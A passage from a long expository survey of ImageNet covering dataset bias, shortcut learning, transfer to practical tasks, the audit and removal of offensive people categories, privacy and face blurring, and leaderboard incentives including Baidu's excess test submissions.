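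These differences matter when a model is tested on pictures from another dataset. Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to find pictures containing cars and scored them by average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with cars above those without. The average score was 53.4 out of 100 on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the others. For the ImageNet classifier, the score fell from 57.4 to 34.4. These drops don't measure bias alone, because some datasets are harder than others. On pictures from PASCAL VOC, the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0 and the one trained on PASCAL VOC scored 35.2. By the standards of 2011, ImageNet was one of the less narrow datasets.

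Later datasets were much larger, and their builders hoped they would be less biased. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three of them: YFCC (100 million images from Flickr), CC (12 million from across the internet) and DataComp (a billion from a public crawl of the web). A modern network identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 percent. With ImageNet in place of DataComp, the network's accuracy rose to 92.7 percent, the highest of the 20 combinations they tried. When they drew three fake "datasets" from a single source as a check, accuracy on new images fell to chance.

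It is less clear what the network was detecting. A network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4 percent accuracy, far above the researchers' score, which would be surprising if the task required understanding what a picture shows. Liu and He tried to remove low-level clues by blurring the images, adding noise, changing the colours and lowering the resolution, and accuracy stayed between 68 and 81 percent.

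Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, found that an image's original size remains a clue after this treatment. Typical image sizes differ between the datasets, and resizing every image to the 224 by 224 pixels that a network takes as input leaves faint traces of the original size. They tested trained networks on 1,000 computer-generated textures with no content. When the textures started out at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83 percent of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, they assigned about half to CC.

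To measure content alone, the same team used a pretrained model to sort the images into three groups by appearance, without information about which dataset each image came from. The groups matched the datasets for only 47 percent of images. Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the difference in content is small, but the method would miss many real differences. The three groups will follow the largest divisions among the pictures, such as people, landscapes and products, so they can fail to match the datasets even when the datasets contain these in quite different proportions.

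Captions provide a better test, because they contain no trace of an image's size. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had a model describe each picture and then trained a classifier on the text alone. The classifier identified which dataset a picture came from 64 percent of the time from one sentence and 66 percent from a paragraph, compared with 82 percent for a network that saw the images. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, and DataComp had more digital graphics. So the datasets differ in what they show, though by less than an accuracy of 85 percent suggests.

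### Chairs on their sides

To show that the differences between datasets make models worse at recognising objects, researchers have to change the suspected feature and measure accuracy again, not just tell the datasets apart.

In photos on the web, a chair is usually upright, seen from the front and standing in a living room. A model can rely on all three regularities, so it may fail on a chair that breaks them. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested this by having 5,982 Mechanical Turk workers photograph things in their own homes. An app told each worker which object to fetch, which of four rooms to put it in, which of 50 rotations to give it and which of three angles to photograph it from. The app chose these at random, so a chair could end up on its side in a bathroom.

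The team kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs, covering 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. In 23 percent of cases, workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. The team threw these out because models recognised them very easily, presumably since the pictures on the screens came from the web.

Barbu and colleagues tested six networks, from AlexNet to PNASNet, on ObjectNet. Accuracy on the categories it shares with ImageNet was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed large. Training on some of the ObjectNet pictures helped only a little, so unfamiliar cameras or lighting are unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

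The random positions don't account for the whole drop. Barbu and colleagues describe the objects as mostly centred and unobstructed, which should make them easy to recognise. Borji (2020) counters in *ObjectNet Dataset* that the photographs are more cluttered than ImageNet's, which often show one object close up. Borji drew a box around the named object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared categories and ran six networks on the boxes alone. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points, and for bananas it went from 27 to 70 percent. But Borji's scores on the uncropped pictures were lower than those Barbu and colleagues reported, and compared with the reported scores the gain was only 10 to 15 points.

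Borji calculates that even a 30-point gain over the original results would leave a gap of at least 15 points. A few labels are wrong and some objects are hard for anyone to recognise, but people in a small pilot study still named about 95 percent of the objects. Most of the remaining gap therefore looks like a real weakness of models trained on ImageNet.

Newer models have narrowed the gap. *DINOv3* (2025) describes an image model that learns from pictures without labels. Its developers trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet, then tested it on other datasets. It scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than DINOv2, the best earlier model of its type. It also beat SigLIP 2 and came close behind PE, another recent model. The classifiers for DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from the same ImageNet pictures, so the 13-point gain must come from the underlying models, which had learned from other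 images.

ImageNet's pictures are probably so typical because people looked at them when choosing which to include. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt used LAIONet, a dataset that has ImageNet's categories but takes its pictures from LAION, a huge web collection of images with captions. A picture gets into LAIONet because of its caption, without anyone looking at it. Workers who look at a picture of a chair tend to accept it if it resembles their idea of a chair. A caption that mentions a chair reveals little about how the chair looks, so odd-looking chairs get in too. Models trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on LAIONet. Recht and colleagues had seen a milder form of this effect, when accuracy rose as they required more votes to include an image.

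### Textures, backgrounds and homes

A patch of grey wrinkled skin is enough to identify an elephant in most photographs, so a model that only has to tell 1,000 categories apart may never need to learn an elephant's shape. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape about 96 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

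The team then trained the same network on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The network now classified images by shape 81 percent of the time, so its bias toward texture had come largely from the training pictures rather than its design. More recent evidence is indirect. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 10 points on artistic renditions of ImageNet categories and by 6 points on sketches. Sketches have little natural texture, so a model that relied on texture as heavily as the 2019 network would do poorly on them.

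Backgrounds are another shortcut. Kai Xiao and colleagues (2020) cut the objects out of ImageNet pictures from nine broad groups and put them on other backgrounds. Networks that saw only the background did much better than chance. When the researchers chose the most damaging background for each object, networks got up to 87.5 percent of the pictures wrong, even though they could recognise the objects. That is a worst case, since few real photographs have backgrounds chosen to cause mistakes. The more accurate networks depended less on backgrounds, which suggests that progress on ImageNet was reducing the problem, but Vasudevan and colleagues still found such mistakes in a strong model in 2022.

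Using the background is sometimes reasonable. Borji points out that people rely on context too, and a small grey rectangle on a desk probably is a computer mouse. Relying on context causes errors when the usual surroundings are missing or appear without the object, as with the dirty dishes that the same model labeled "dishwasher".

Household objects also look different across countries. Soap may be a bar on a stone in one home and a pump bottle in another. Terrance DeVries and colleagues (2019) ran six object recognition systems, most of them commercial services, on photographs of everyday items from homes in 54 countries. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for homes with a monthly income below $50 than for those above $3,500. It was 15 to 20 points lower for homes in Somalia or Burkina Faso than for those in the United States.

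A system could do well on web photographs by learning what soap looks like in rich countries, because those countries supply most of the pictures. The companies did not train these systems on ImageNet alone, so the result is evidence about web photographs in general. An average accuracy score can't reveal the problem, because the homes where a system does badly make up little or none of the test.

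### ImageNet's best designs on other datasets

ImageNet's biased pictures didn't necessarily mislead the field. Researchers used the dataset mainly to decide which network designs were better, and the better designs might still score higher on a dataset full of upright chairs.

In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2019), Simon Kornblith and colleagues ran the first large test of whether progress on ImageNet carried over to other tasks. They took 16 networks trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on 12 other datasets, continuing their training on pictures from each new task. Networks that did better on ImageNet nearly always also did better after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.96.

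But those networks had all started from ImageNet's pictures, and many of the 12 datasets resembled it. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, wanted to know whether the field would have made the same progress if its benchmark had been a very different dataset. They built one with the same size as ImageNet's training set, or roughly so: 1,000 categories with 1,000 images each. In most other respects they made it as different as they could:

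- The categories are nouns from WordNet that are not in ImageNet, such as "cleats" and "batter".
- The pictures come from LAION. A language model that had never seen an image picked those whose captions best matched the definition of the category.
- Nobody checked the labels, so many of them are wrong.

A classifier could tell ImageNot pictures from ImageNet pictures 97 percent of the time.

They then trained nine well-known designs on ImageNot from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy was far lower, at roughly 40 to 60 percent compared with 57 to 85 percent, but the best design scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Across all nine designs, accuracy relative to AlexNet's had a correlation of 0.99 between the two datasets, and a line fitted to these ratios had a slope of 1.01.

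An experimenter who knows the expected order can accidentally produce it by tuning any model that seems out of place. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget in advance and widened the range of settings only when a model failed to train at all. Two nearly tied designs could still have changed places by chance, so the perfect match is partly luck, and the close agreement in the size of the gains is more convincing.

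This is the best evidence that ImageNet's particular pictures, categories and labels mattered little to the choice among these nine designs. Salaudeen and Hardt go further and suggest that a field organised around ImageNot could have made the same improvements. That doesn't quite follow, because all nine designs became famous by doing well on ImageNet. A design invented in 2015 that suited ImageNot's pictures but scored badly on ImageNet would probably never have become well known, so it would not be among the nine. The experiment therefore can't show what the field overlooked, even though it shows that ImageNet's winners were real improvements.

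ImageNot's noisy labels were good enough for ranking designs, but networks trained on it learned less useful features than those trained on ImageNet. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on CIFAR-10. The networks trained on ImageNet did notably better.

### Six tasks from outside the web

ImageNot is still a collection of web pictures, as were all 12 datasets that Kornblith and colleagues used. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six tasks with pictures taken for a practical purpose. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each task, with extensive hyperparameter tuning. The networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from 57 to 83 percent.

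Across all 19 networks, those that scored higher on ImageNet generally did better on the new tasks, largely because the oldest and smallest networks did badly. Among networks above 70 percent on ImageNet, roughly those from VGG (2014) on, the relationship was much weaker. The slope in the table is the number of points gained on the task for each extra point on ImageNet, with every task scored from 0 to 100.

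| Task | Pictures | Slope | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating proteins in cells | Microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Identifying wild animals | Automatic camera traps | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Detecting melanoma | Skin lesions | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diagnosing cassava disease | Leaves, taken with a cheap camera | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | Retinal scans | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Classifying land use | Satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

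An increase from 70 to 83 percent on ImageNet, which took the field years, would bring about four points on the protein task and a quarter of a point on cassava leaves. Even these slopes are uncertain because the correlations are low. The melanoma result also depends on the scoring rule. Fang and colleagues scored networks by how well they rank malignant lesions above harmless ones, and found a stronger relationship when they used accuracy instead.

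A flat line can also mean that a task is already solved. This is probably true of the satellite images, where every network above 60 percent on ImageNet scored more than 98.5 percent. The retinal scans, which came from a Kaggle contest, still left room for improvement, but a better ImageNet design was not the way to achieve it. The contest's winning entry scored 0.936 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. Fang and colleagues used more training data, larger images and more varied distortions of the training pictures, and got 0.896 from a ResNet-50 and 0.890 from the deeper ResNet-152, which does better on ImageNet. The distortions alone added about 0.03.

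The contest on cassava leaves had similar results. Its winner reported 89.5 percent accuracy for an EfficientNet, 89.4 for a MobileNet (built to run on phones), and 88.8 for a vision transformer. Combining several models raised accuracy to 91.3 percent.

### What separates the two sets of results

Fang and colleagues checked several simple explanations for their disagreement with the 2019 study. The small number of categories in their tasks, from 2 to 28, doesn't seem to explain it, because CIFAR-10 has only ten and they still found a strong correlation with ImageNet when they ran it through their own set-up. The training sets were of similar size in both studies. The number of parameters in a network didn't predict its performance either.

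They think the source of the pictures matters most. Their six tasks are further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets are, by a standard measure of the distance between sets of images. If a task uses web photographs, training larger networks on more web photographs will eventually cover similar pictures, but there is no such guarantee for pictures of retinas or leaves.

This explains the difference between the two studies better than the differences among the six tasks. The protein task gained the most from better ImageNet models, even though its microscope images of cells look nothing like ImageNet's pictures. The leaf task uses photographs that look much more like ImageNet's, and it gained almost nothing. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help on tasks with a lot of room for improvement, which fits the results for the protein task but not for the retinal scans.

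Retraining seems to matter too. The ObjectNet photographs didn't come from the web either, but accuracy on them rose with accuracy on ImageNet. The networks sorted those photographs into ImageNet categories without training on any of them, so they relied entirely on their earlier training. In the six practical tasks, every network was first trained on thousands of examples from the task itself. An older network can learn what it needs from those examples, so a better starting point matters less. Retraining alone doesn't cancel the advantage of a better design, since the gains survived it on ImageNot and on the 12 web datasets. The gains mostly disappeared when the pictures came from outside the web and the networks had also been retrained on such pictures.

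That is an inference from a handful of studies that differ in other ways, and at least one result complicates it. Tuggener and colleagues (2021), whose work Fang and colleagues describe, tested 500 network designs on a mixture of web and other datasets. Accuracy on ImageNet predicted accuracy on those datasets poorly when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they had first been trained on ImageNet. So part of what carries over may come from training on ImageNet's pictures rather than from the designs that researchers developed on them.

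Broader training data has helped where newer designs did not. Fang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP models, which had learned from a very large and varied set of captioned web pictures. The largest beat all 19 ImageNet networks on four of the six tasks, and on all six when it took larger images. But it also differed from them in design. When Fang and colleagues compared networks of the same design, the extra data helped with animals, proteins and cassava leaves, but its effect on the other three tasks was less clear.

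On four of the six tasks, a network's average performance on the other five predicted its rank better than its ImageNet accuracy did, even though retinas, leaves, proteins and wild animals have little in common. The networks therefore differed in some generally useful way that ImageNet accuracy did not measure.

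## Categories for people that no accuracy score examined

The studies of ImageNet's photographs, labels and network designs are all about how well a model chooses from ImageNet's list of categories. Some report inaccurate or duplicated category names, but none addresses whether anyone should apply such a name to a photograph of a stranger. The question hardly comes up for dogs and furniture, but the full database also had 2,832 categories of people, with about 1.18 million images, or 8 percent of the total. These categories included racial and sexual slurs, and moral judgements such as "loser" and "hypocrite".

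### How insults became image labels

The category names came from WordNet, whose compilers had good reason to include insults, since people use them. ImageNet's builders tried to keep them out. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019), an audit co-written by two of those builders, reports that the 2009 team dropped every category that WordNet's definition marked as "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or a "slur". But WordNet's lexicographers often hadn't marked insults this way, so offensive categories remained.

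Search engines then supplied pictures for the remaining words. Yang and colleagues explain in a post on the ImageNet website that these engines relied mostly on captions and tags at the time. A photograph could presumably become a candidate for "loser" because someone had used the word in a joking caption.

Crowd workers did not reliably filter out categories that have no particular look, for several reasons. People tend to say yes when asked whether a picture shows a given thing. The higher vote threshold for hard categories reduced the number of accepted images, but with over 160 million candidates across the database, some usually got through. Search engines also returned the most distinctive pictures for each word. Nobody can reliably tell from a photograph that a person comes from the Bahamas, but a search for "Bahamian" produced people in traditional costume, and workers could agree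 on those. Workers also only had to judge the pictures, not whether the category made sense.

*Excavating AI* (2019), by the AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, describes some of the results. A child in sunglasses was labeled a "failure, loser", a pregnant woman asleep on a plane a "snob", and a young woman on a beach towel a "kleptomaniac". ImageNet also had separate categories for assistant professors and associate professors.

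### How the audit sorted the categories

Yang and colleagues first looked for unsafe names. Twelve graduate students in their department, from four countries, read the names and definitions and marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. Offensive names, such as slurs and profanity, are insulting in any context. Sensitive names could offend if misapplied. They included names relating to religion, nationality, politics, sex and sexual orientation, as well as unflattering words such as "underling". If in doubt, the students were to mark a name as unsafe.

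By these rules, 1,593 of the 2,832 categories were unsafe, but most were not slurs. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reports that 438 were offensive and 1,155 were sensitive. The students' instructions list "Christian", "Russian" and "woman" as examples of sensitive names, so the total partly reflects how cautious the team was. Still, a filter for offensive words had missed 438 offensive categories, which is a lot.

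Yang and colleagues next tested which of the 1,239 safe categories had a recognisable look. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how easy it was to form a mental image of each one, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). They mixed in 20 names with obvious answers, such as "nurse" and "agnostic", and discarded all the ratings of workers who did badly on these. They collected ratings for each category until three new ones in a row fell within one standard deviation of the earlier average, which took about nine ratings per category.

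The median score was 2.60, and only 158 categories scored 4 or more. The team recommended that nobody train models on the rest. (Their website post gives a figure of 219 out of 2,394, which also covers the sensitive categories.)

| Group | Categories | Images | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive | 438 | 600,040, including sensitive | Slurs, profanity |
| Sensitive | 1,155 | Included above | Orphan, separatist, Zen Buddhist |
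| Safe but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | Demographer, policyholder, vegetarian |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | Beekeeper, gymnast, trumpeter |

People can picture some categories that they couldn't recognise in a photograph. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5.0 and "sister" 4.6, perhaps because the raters thought of their own relatives, but no photograph of a woman shows that she is somebody's sister. Familiarity also affected the scores, with "peasant" at 3.36 and "cotter", a peasant in the Scottish Highlands, at 1.70. Some of the 158 categories therefore can't be judged by sight either, and Yang and colleagues stress that even a "safe" name may be wrong to infer from someone's appearance.

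### High accuracy on categories without a look

An experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that researchers can't rely on low accuracy scores to reveal categories that make no visual sense. They trained a ResNet-34, a standard network, to distinguish 143 of the safe categories, each with at least 1,000 images. On new images, it was right 63.8 percent of the time for categories that people found easy to picture and 53.0 percent for the others. Random guessing would have been right 0.7 percent of the time.

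The network had therefore learned to recognise some categories that the raters found hard to picture. "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, was rated only 2.5 for ease of picturing, but the network classified 89 percent of the images correctly. Many of them showed ancient artefacts, which some workers had accepted without reading the definition properly. "Bridegroom" was rated 5.0, but the network classified only 40 percent of the images correctly, mainly because ImageNet had a second bridegroom category with almost the same definition. "Conversational partner" was rated 1.8, and the network classified 20.5 percent of the images correctly.

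As with "desktop computer", a model could learn which kind of picture the selection process favoured. A category is easier to score well on if its pictures all follow one stereotype, so on a leaderboard that covered all the people categories, learning these stereotypes would have looked like progress.

### Who appears in the pictures

Yang and colleagues also checked who appeared in the pictures. They drew 100 images from each of the 139 categories that were safe, easy to picture and had at least 100 images. Crowd workers recorded the apparent gender, skin colour and age group of everyone who seemed to belong to the category. At least two workers had to agree on each answer.

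Women were underrepresented overall. On average, only 6.2 percent of a category's images showed someone with dark skin. The exceptions mostly followed stereotypes, such as "rapper" at 66.4 percent and "basketball player" at 34.5 percent. The figure for "first lady" was 51.9 percent because most of those pictures showed Michelle Obama.

The team decided not to publish the answers for individual images, since a wrong guess about gender or age could distress the person in the photograph. They proposed a web tool that would balance a category by leaving out images of overrepresented groups. It could balance 131 of the 139 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by adult age group. But researchers can't use such a tool to measure whether a model makes more mistakes on one group than on another, because that requires a label for each image.

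### ImageNet Roulette and the removal of images

The audit began in September 2018. In January 2019 the ImageNet team disabled downloads of everything except the 1,000 challenge categories, and outsiders didn't know why. Barber (2019) reports in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think* that a graduate student studying bias in ImageNet asked the team for the data, got no answer and assumed the old website had technical problems. Yang and colleagues submitted their paper for review in August.

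On September 12, 2019, Crawford and Paglen opened "Training Humans", an exhibition about training datasets, at the Fondazione Prada in Milan. Their online tool, ImageNet Roulette, went viral the same month. It found the face in an uploaded photograph and passed it to a model trained only on ImageNet's people categories, which returned one of 2,395 labels. Some results were harmless. *ImageNet Roulette Highlights Bias in A.I. See For Yourself* (Newcomb, 2019) mentions a platinum blonde woman labelled as someone with artificially coloured hair. But Ruiz reports that people of colour got racist slurs, and that one Black user got only racial labels whatever picture he uploaded. In *ImageNet Roulette*, Paglen calls the project a provocation meant to expose the categories in the training data.

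On September 17 the ImageNet team published a summary of the audit and announced that it would remove the 1,593 unsafe categories and their 600,040 images. "Excavating AI" is dated two days later. Crawford and Paglen welcomed the removal, said ImageNet Roulette had "achieved its aims" and took it offline after September 27.

The dates show that the audit was nearly finished before the art project's tool went viral, although news coverage linked the removal to the project. The publicity brought the categories to the attention of people who would never have read the paper, and it may have sped up the announcement, which came out before the paper was available.

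The removal took another year and a half. On March 11, 2021, ImageNet (2021) announced that the official download no longer included 2,702 of the people categories. That leaves 130, fewer than the 158 the audit had recommended keeping.

### Three categories out of a thousand

The ImageNet team's main reply to the critics was that hardly anyone used these images. Princeton University's *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets* makes the same point. Researchers nearly always worked with the 1,000 challenge categories, and only three of those are for people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. All three passed the audit easily. (Crawford and Paglen write that the challenge left out the "person" category altogether, which is not quite right.)

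This reply is largely correct about how the data was used, and it also explains why the problem went unnoticed for ten years. People made up 13 percent of the categories in the full database, but only 0.3 percent of those in the challenge. A model that failed on all three of the challenge's categories for people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player) would have lost 0.3 percentage points of accuracy. None of the slurs was among the challenge's categories, so no model in the contest could output one or have its score affected by one. New test photographs and corrected labels for the same 1,000 categories could not have revealed the slurs either. Finding them required people to read the full database's category names, and twelve graduate students were enough to do it.

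Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who has studied bias in ImageNet, told Barber that ImageNet's non-people categories deserve more attention. About 15 percent of their images contain people. A model could learn to associate Black people with basketballs, or young white men with computers, and these associations are more likely to end up in widely used models than anything from the people categories.

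Crawford and Paglen object more generally that deleting offensive words or balancing skin tones can't fix a dataset like this, because any scheme for classifying people reflects somebody's politics. The audit partly supports them, since most of the categories failed for reasons other than being insulting. Still, some categories are worse than others. "Gymnast" at least refers to something a photograph can show, while "kleptomaniac" does not, and removing labels of the second kind does reduce the harm.

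They also objected to the way the images disappeared. Paglen told Barber that copies would continue to circulate, but that without an official version the biases would be harder to reproduce and study. Barber reports that the ImageNet team was willing to discuss making the data available to researchers again.

### The dispute over "Excavating AI"

The most detailed criticism of Crawford and Paglen comes from Michael Lyons, one of the creators of JAFFE, a set of 213 photographs of facial expressions by ten Japanese women. "Excavating AI" uses JAFFE as its first example of a training set. It claims that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that the dataset rests on assumptions such as a fixed link between a person's expression and true feelings.

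Lyons (2021), in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated*, replies that the team made the photographs in 1996 for a psychology experiment that compared a mathematical model of faces with people's perception of them. Sixty observers rated how strongly each picture expressed six emotions. A file that comes with the images includes a warning that no expression is purely one emotion. The women were posing, and the researchers never claimed to know what they felt.

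Lyons is right about why the dataset exists. In November 2021 the journal that had reprinted Crawford and Paglen's essay published a correction removing the sentence about JAFFE's purpose. But JAFFE became a popular benchmark for programs that classify expressions, and users who ignored the ratings and the warning could make the assumptions that the essay describes. Lyons had already publicly questioned the value of optimising programs for such benchmarks in 2007, and warned that classifying expressions was not the same problem as recognising emotions.

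The other complaint is about consent. "Excavating AI" criticises ImageNet's builders for taking people's selfies and holiday photos without their knowledge. Yet Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, points out that the Milan exhibition showed JAFFE faces without anyone asking the women or the researchers, although the terms of use allowed only non-commercial scientific research. Visitors' photographs of the display spread online, and Getty Images offered a picture of one woman's face for sale until Lyons got it taken down. The Fondazione Prada maintained that the exhibition counted as non-commercial scientific research. Crawford said in an interview that people who recognised themselves could have their pictures removed, but Lyons answers that consent has to come first. The journal's correction also removed a figure over concerns about copyright and consent.

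Lyons has an obvious stake and discloses it. The objections are well documented, but they concern JAFFE and the exhibition. They don't weaken the case against ImageNet's people categories, which the audit confirmed independently.

### Strangers in the challenge images

The people in ImageNet's photographs had not agreed to be there either, and this problem does extend to the 1,000 challenge categories. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane used several models to search the challenge images for people and sexual content, then checked the suspicious ones by hand. They found about 60 pictures that were pornographic, showed exposed private parts, or were secretly taken of women on beaches or up their skirts. These were in ordinary categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They could easily identify some of the women, including teachers and professors, with a commercial face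 search engine.

Sixty images out of 1.4 million have no noticeable effect on accuracy, but each could do serious harm to the woman in it. Prabhu and Birhane also reject the common defence that many online photographs carry a Creative Commons licence, because such a licence covers the photographer's copyright and doesn't show that the person in the picture consented.

Prabhu and Birhane suggested remedies including replacing the worst images with ones whose subjects had consented and been paid, telling crowd workers to filter out unethical pictures, and blurring faces. The ImageNet team was already working on face blurring. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a face detector on all the challenge images and had crowd workers correct the results. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, 17 percent of the total. Prabhu and Birhane had estimated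 8 to 10 percent using only automatic methods, which probably missed many faces. In 106 of the 1,000 categories, more than half of the images contained a face.

The team then trained 15 networks on the original images and again on versions with blurred faces, three times each. Blurring lowered top-1 accuracy by an average of 0.7 points and top-5 accuracy by 0.4. Covering the faces with grey boxes lowered them by 0.9 and 0.7 points. The networks ranked in the same order on the blurred images, except that two were no longer tied, so researchers could have used those images to compare designs almost as well.

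Accuracy fell more than average for objects that people wear or hold near their faces. Top-5 accuracy fell by 8.7 points for "mask" and 8.9 for "harmonica". Networks trained on blurred images did about as well as those trained on the original images when the team retrained them to recognise objects and scenes. Results on a task about faces varied by network, with no consistent loss.

Blurring faces doesn't guarantee privacy, since clothing or height can still identify someone. It also does nothing about the photographs that were taken secretly. Still, it was an easy improvement that had been available all along, and a contest that scored only accuracy gave nobody a reason to look for it.

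### What is still in circulation

In 2021 the challenge dataset's creators planned to replace the original images with the blurred ones, according to VentureBeat's *ImageNet creators find blurring faces for privacy has a minimal impact*. That can't change the copies researchers had already downloaded. Removing images from the full database can't change existing copies either, and that database was publicly available for ten years. Crawford and Paglen made a backup before most of the images disappeared, and in September 2019 the web addresses of the original images could still be downloaded.

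Other datasets also took their category names from WordNet. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of the 1,593 unsafe categories in Tencent ML-Images, a collection of 18 million pictures. They also found slurs in Tiny Images, the collection of 79 million pictures from which CIFAR-10 came. Tiny Images' creators withdrew the collection in 2020 after the press reported on the study.

Nobody seems to have counted how many models learned from the people categories. Researchers rarely used these categories in work on people, but some developers trained models on the full hierarchy because it was larger. For example, Google researchers trained versions of the Vision Transformer, published in 2020, on all of the roughly 21,000 categories. Developers who adapt such a model to a new task normally replace its last layer, which assigns the category names, so the adapted model can't output the old insults.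 Replacing that layer doesn't undo what the earlier layers learned from pictures sorted under those names.

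## How leaderboards shaped what researchers worked on

ImageNet rankings were based on accuracy, so researchers didn't move up by blurring faces in the images, reviewing the category names, making models easier to understand, or getting them to learn from fewer pictures. When a field judges papers mainly by accuracy, researchers take a risk if they spend a year on anything else.

### Why a record was the safest thing to aim for

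Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draw on interviews and archives to describe an early competition in speech recognition. In 1985 DARPA wanted to fund the field again, but its reputation was poor and the budget was small. Allen Sears, a program manager, proposed a competition in which programs would transcribe new recordings and the most accurate team would get the grant. The first contest, in 1987, matched a program with hand-written rules against a statistical one, a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly that year and clearly the next, when five more teams took part. These results settled a dispute that years of debate had not resolved, even though counting correct words was a crude measure.

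The method spread to most of machine learning and changed what authors had to show. Authors print their score beside the best one so far on a public leaderboard, in bold if theirs is higher, so reviewers can easily see whether the paper sets a record. Koch and Peterson report that setting a record eventually replaced theoretical novelty as a requirement for acceptance at the main conferences, though a record alone wasn't enough.

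The easiest way to set a record is to take the current best model and improve a detail. An unfamiliar method has to beat models that hundreds of people have already tuned, and work on a question with no benchmark produces no score to report. Fewer people then work on either, so the unfamiliar method stays behind. This complaint predates deep learning. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 1995 Lorenza Saitta criticised the "dull papers" that people could publish on small variations of existing algorithms.

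Some of these small gains were probably luck. Trosten, in *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research*, notes that researchers typically judge a new method on a single training run. For *ResNet strikes back* (2021), Wightman, Touvron and Jégou trained the same network 100 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the images. Accuracy on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 79.50 to 79.98 percent, averaging 79.72. A team that kept its luckiest run could therefore report a gain of a quarter of a point without improving its method. The run that scored highest on the validation set did not score highest on ImageNetV2.

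### Baidu's 200 submissions

In early 2015 three companies were competing over tenths of a percentage point on ImageNet. Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent on February 6, Google reported 4.8 percent five days later, and the Chinese search company Baidu reported 4.58 percent on May 11 (AIwire, 2015).

On June 2, ImageNet (2015) announced that a Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions to the test server since late November. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 in that time. The team made more than 40 submissions over five days in March.

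The organisers thought this let the team pick the best-scoring of many similar models and use the test results to decide what to develop next. They told Baidu that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The team apologised for a "mistake". A Baidu review then found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. The company fired Ren Wu, the lead author of the paper reporting the results, according to VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules*.

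Luck alone would have improved Baidu's result only slightly. On 100,000 test images, an error rate near 4.6 percent has a standard deviation of about 0.07 percentage points. By a rough calculation, the best-scoring of 200 equally good models would look nearly 0.2 points better than it was, or less if the models made similar mistakes. That is most of Baidu's 0.22-point lead over Google, but only a small part of its improvement from the 5.98 percent it had announced earlier. Extra submissions could therefore decide which of several nearly equal teams came first, while barely changing their error rates. Nobody can say how much the team gained from using the test results to guide its development.

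### Better recipes for an old design

Readers of a leaderboard tend to credit a higher score to a newer network design. But a network's accuracy also depends on its training recipe, which covers such things as how long it trains and how the developers crop, recolour and blend the training pictures. Wightman and colleagues write this as

accuracy = f(A, T, N),

where A is the architecture (the design), T is the training recipe, and N is noise, including any overfitting from picking the best of many attempts. Authors who propose a new architecture often compare it with published scores for older ones, which other people trained with weaker recipes. Both A and T have then changed, and the paper usually gives A the credit.

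To measure the effect of the training procedure, Wightman and colleagues changed only how they trained ResNet-50, a design from 2015. The table compares their best result with those from earlier training recipes for the same network.

| Recipe | Passes through the training images | Top-1 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original ResNet | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch library | 90 | 76.1% |
| DeiT | 300 | 78.4% |
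| FAMS | 400 | 79.5% |
| *ResNet strikes back*, longest version | 600 | 80.4% |

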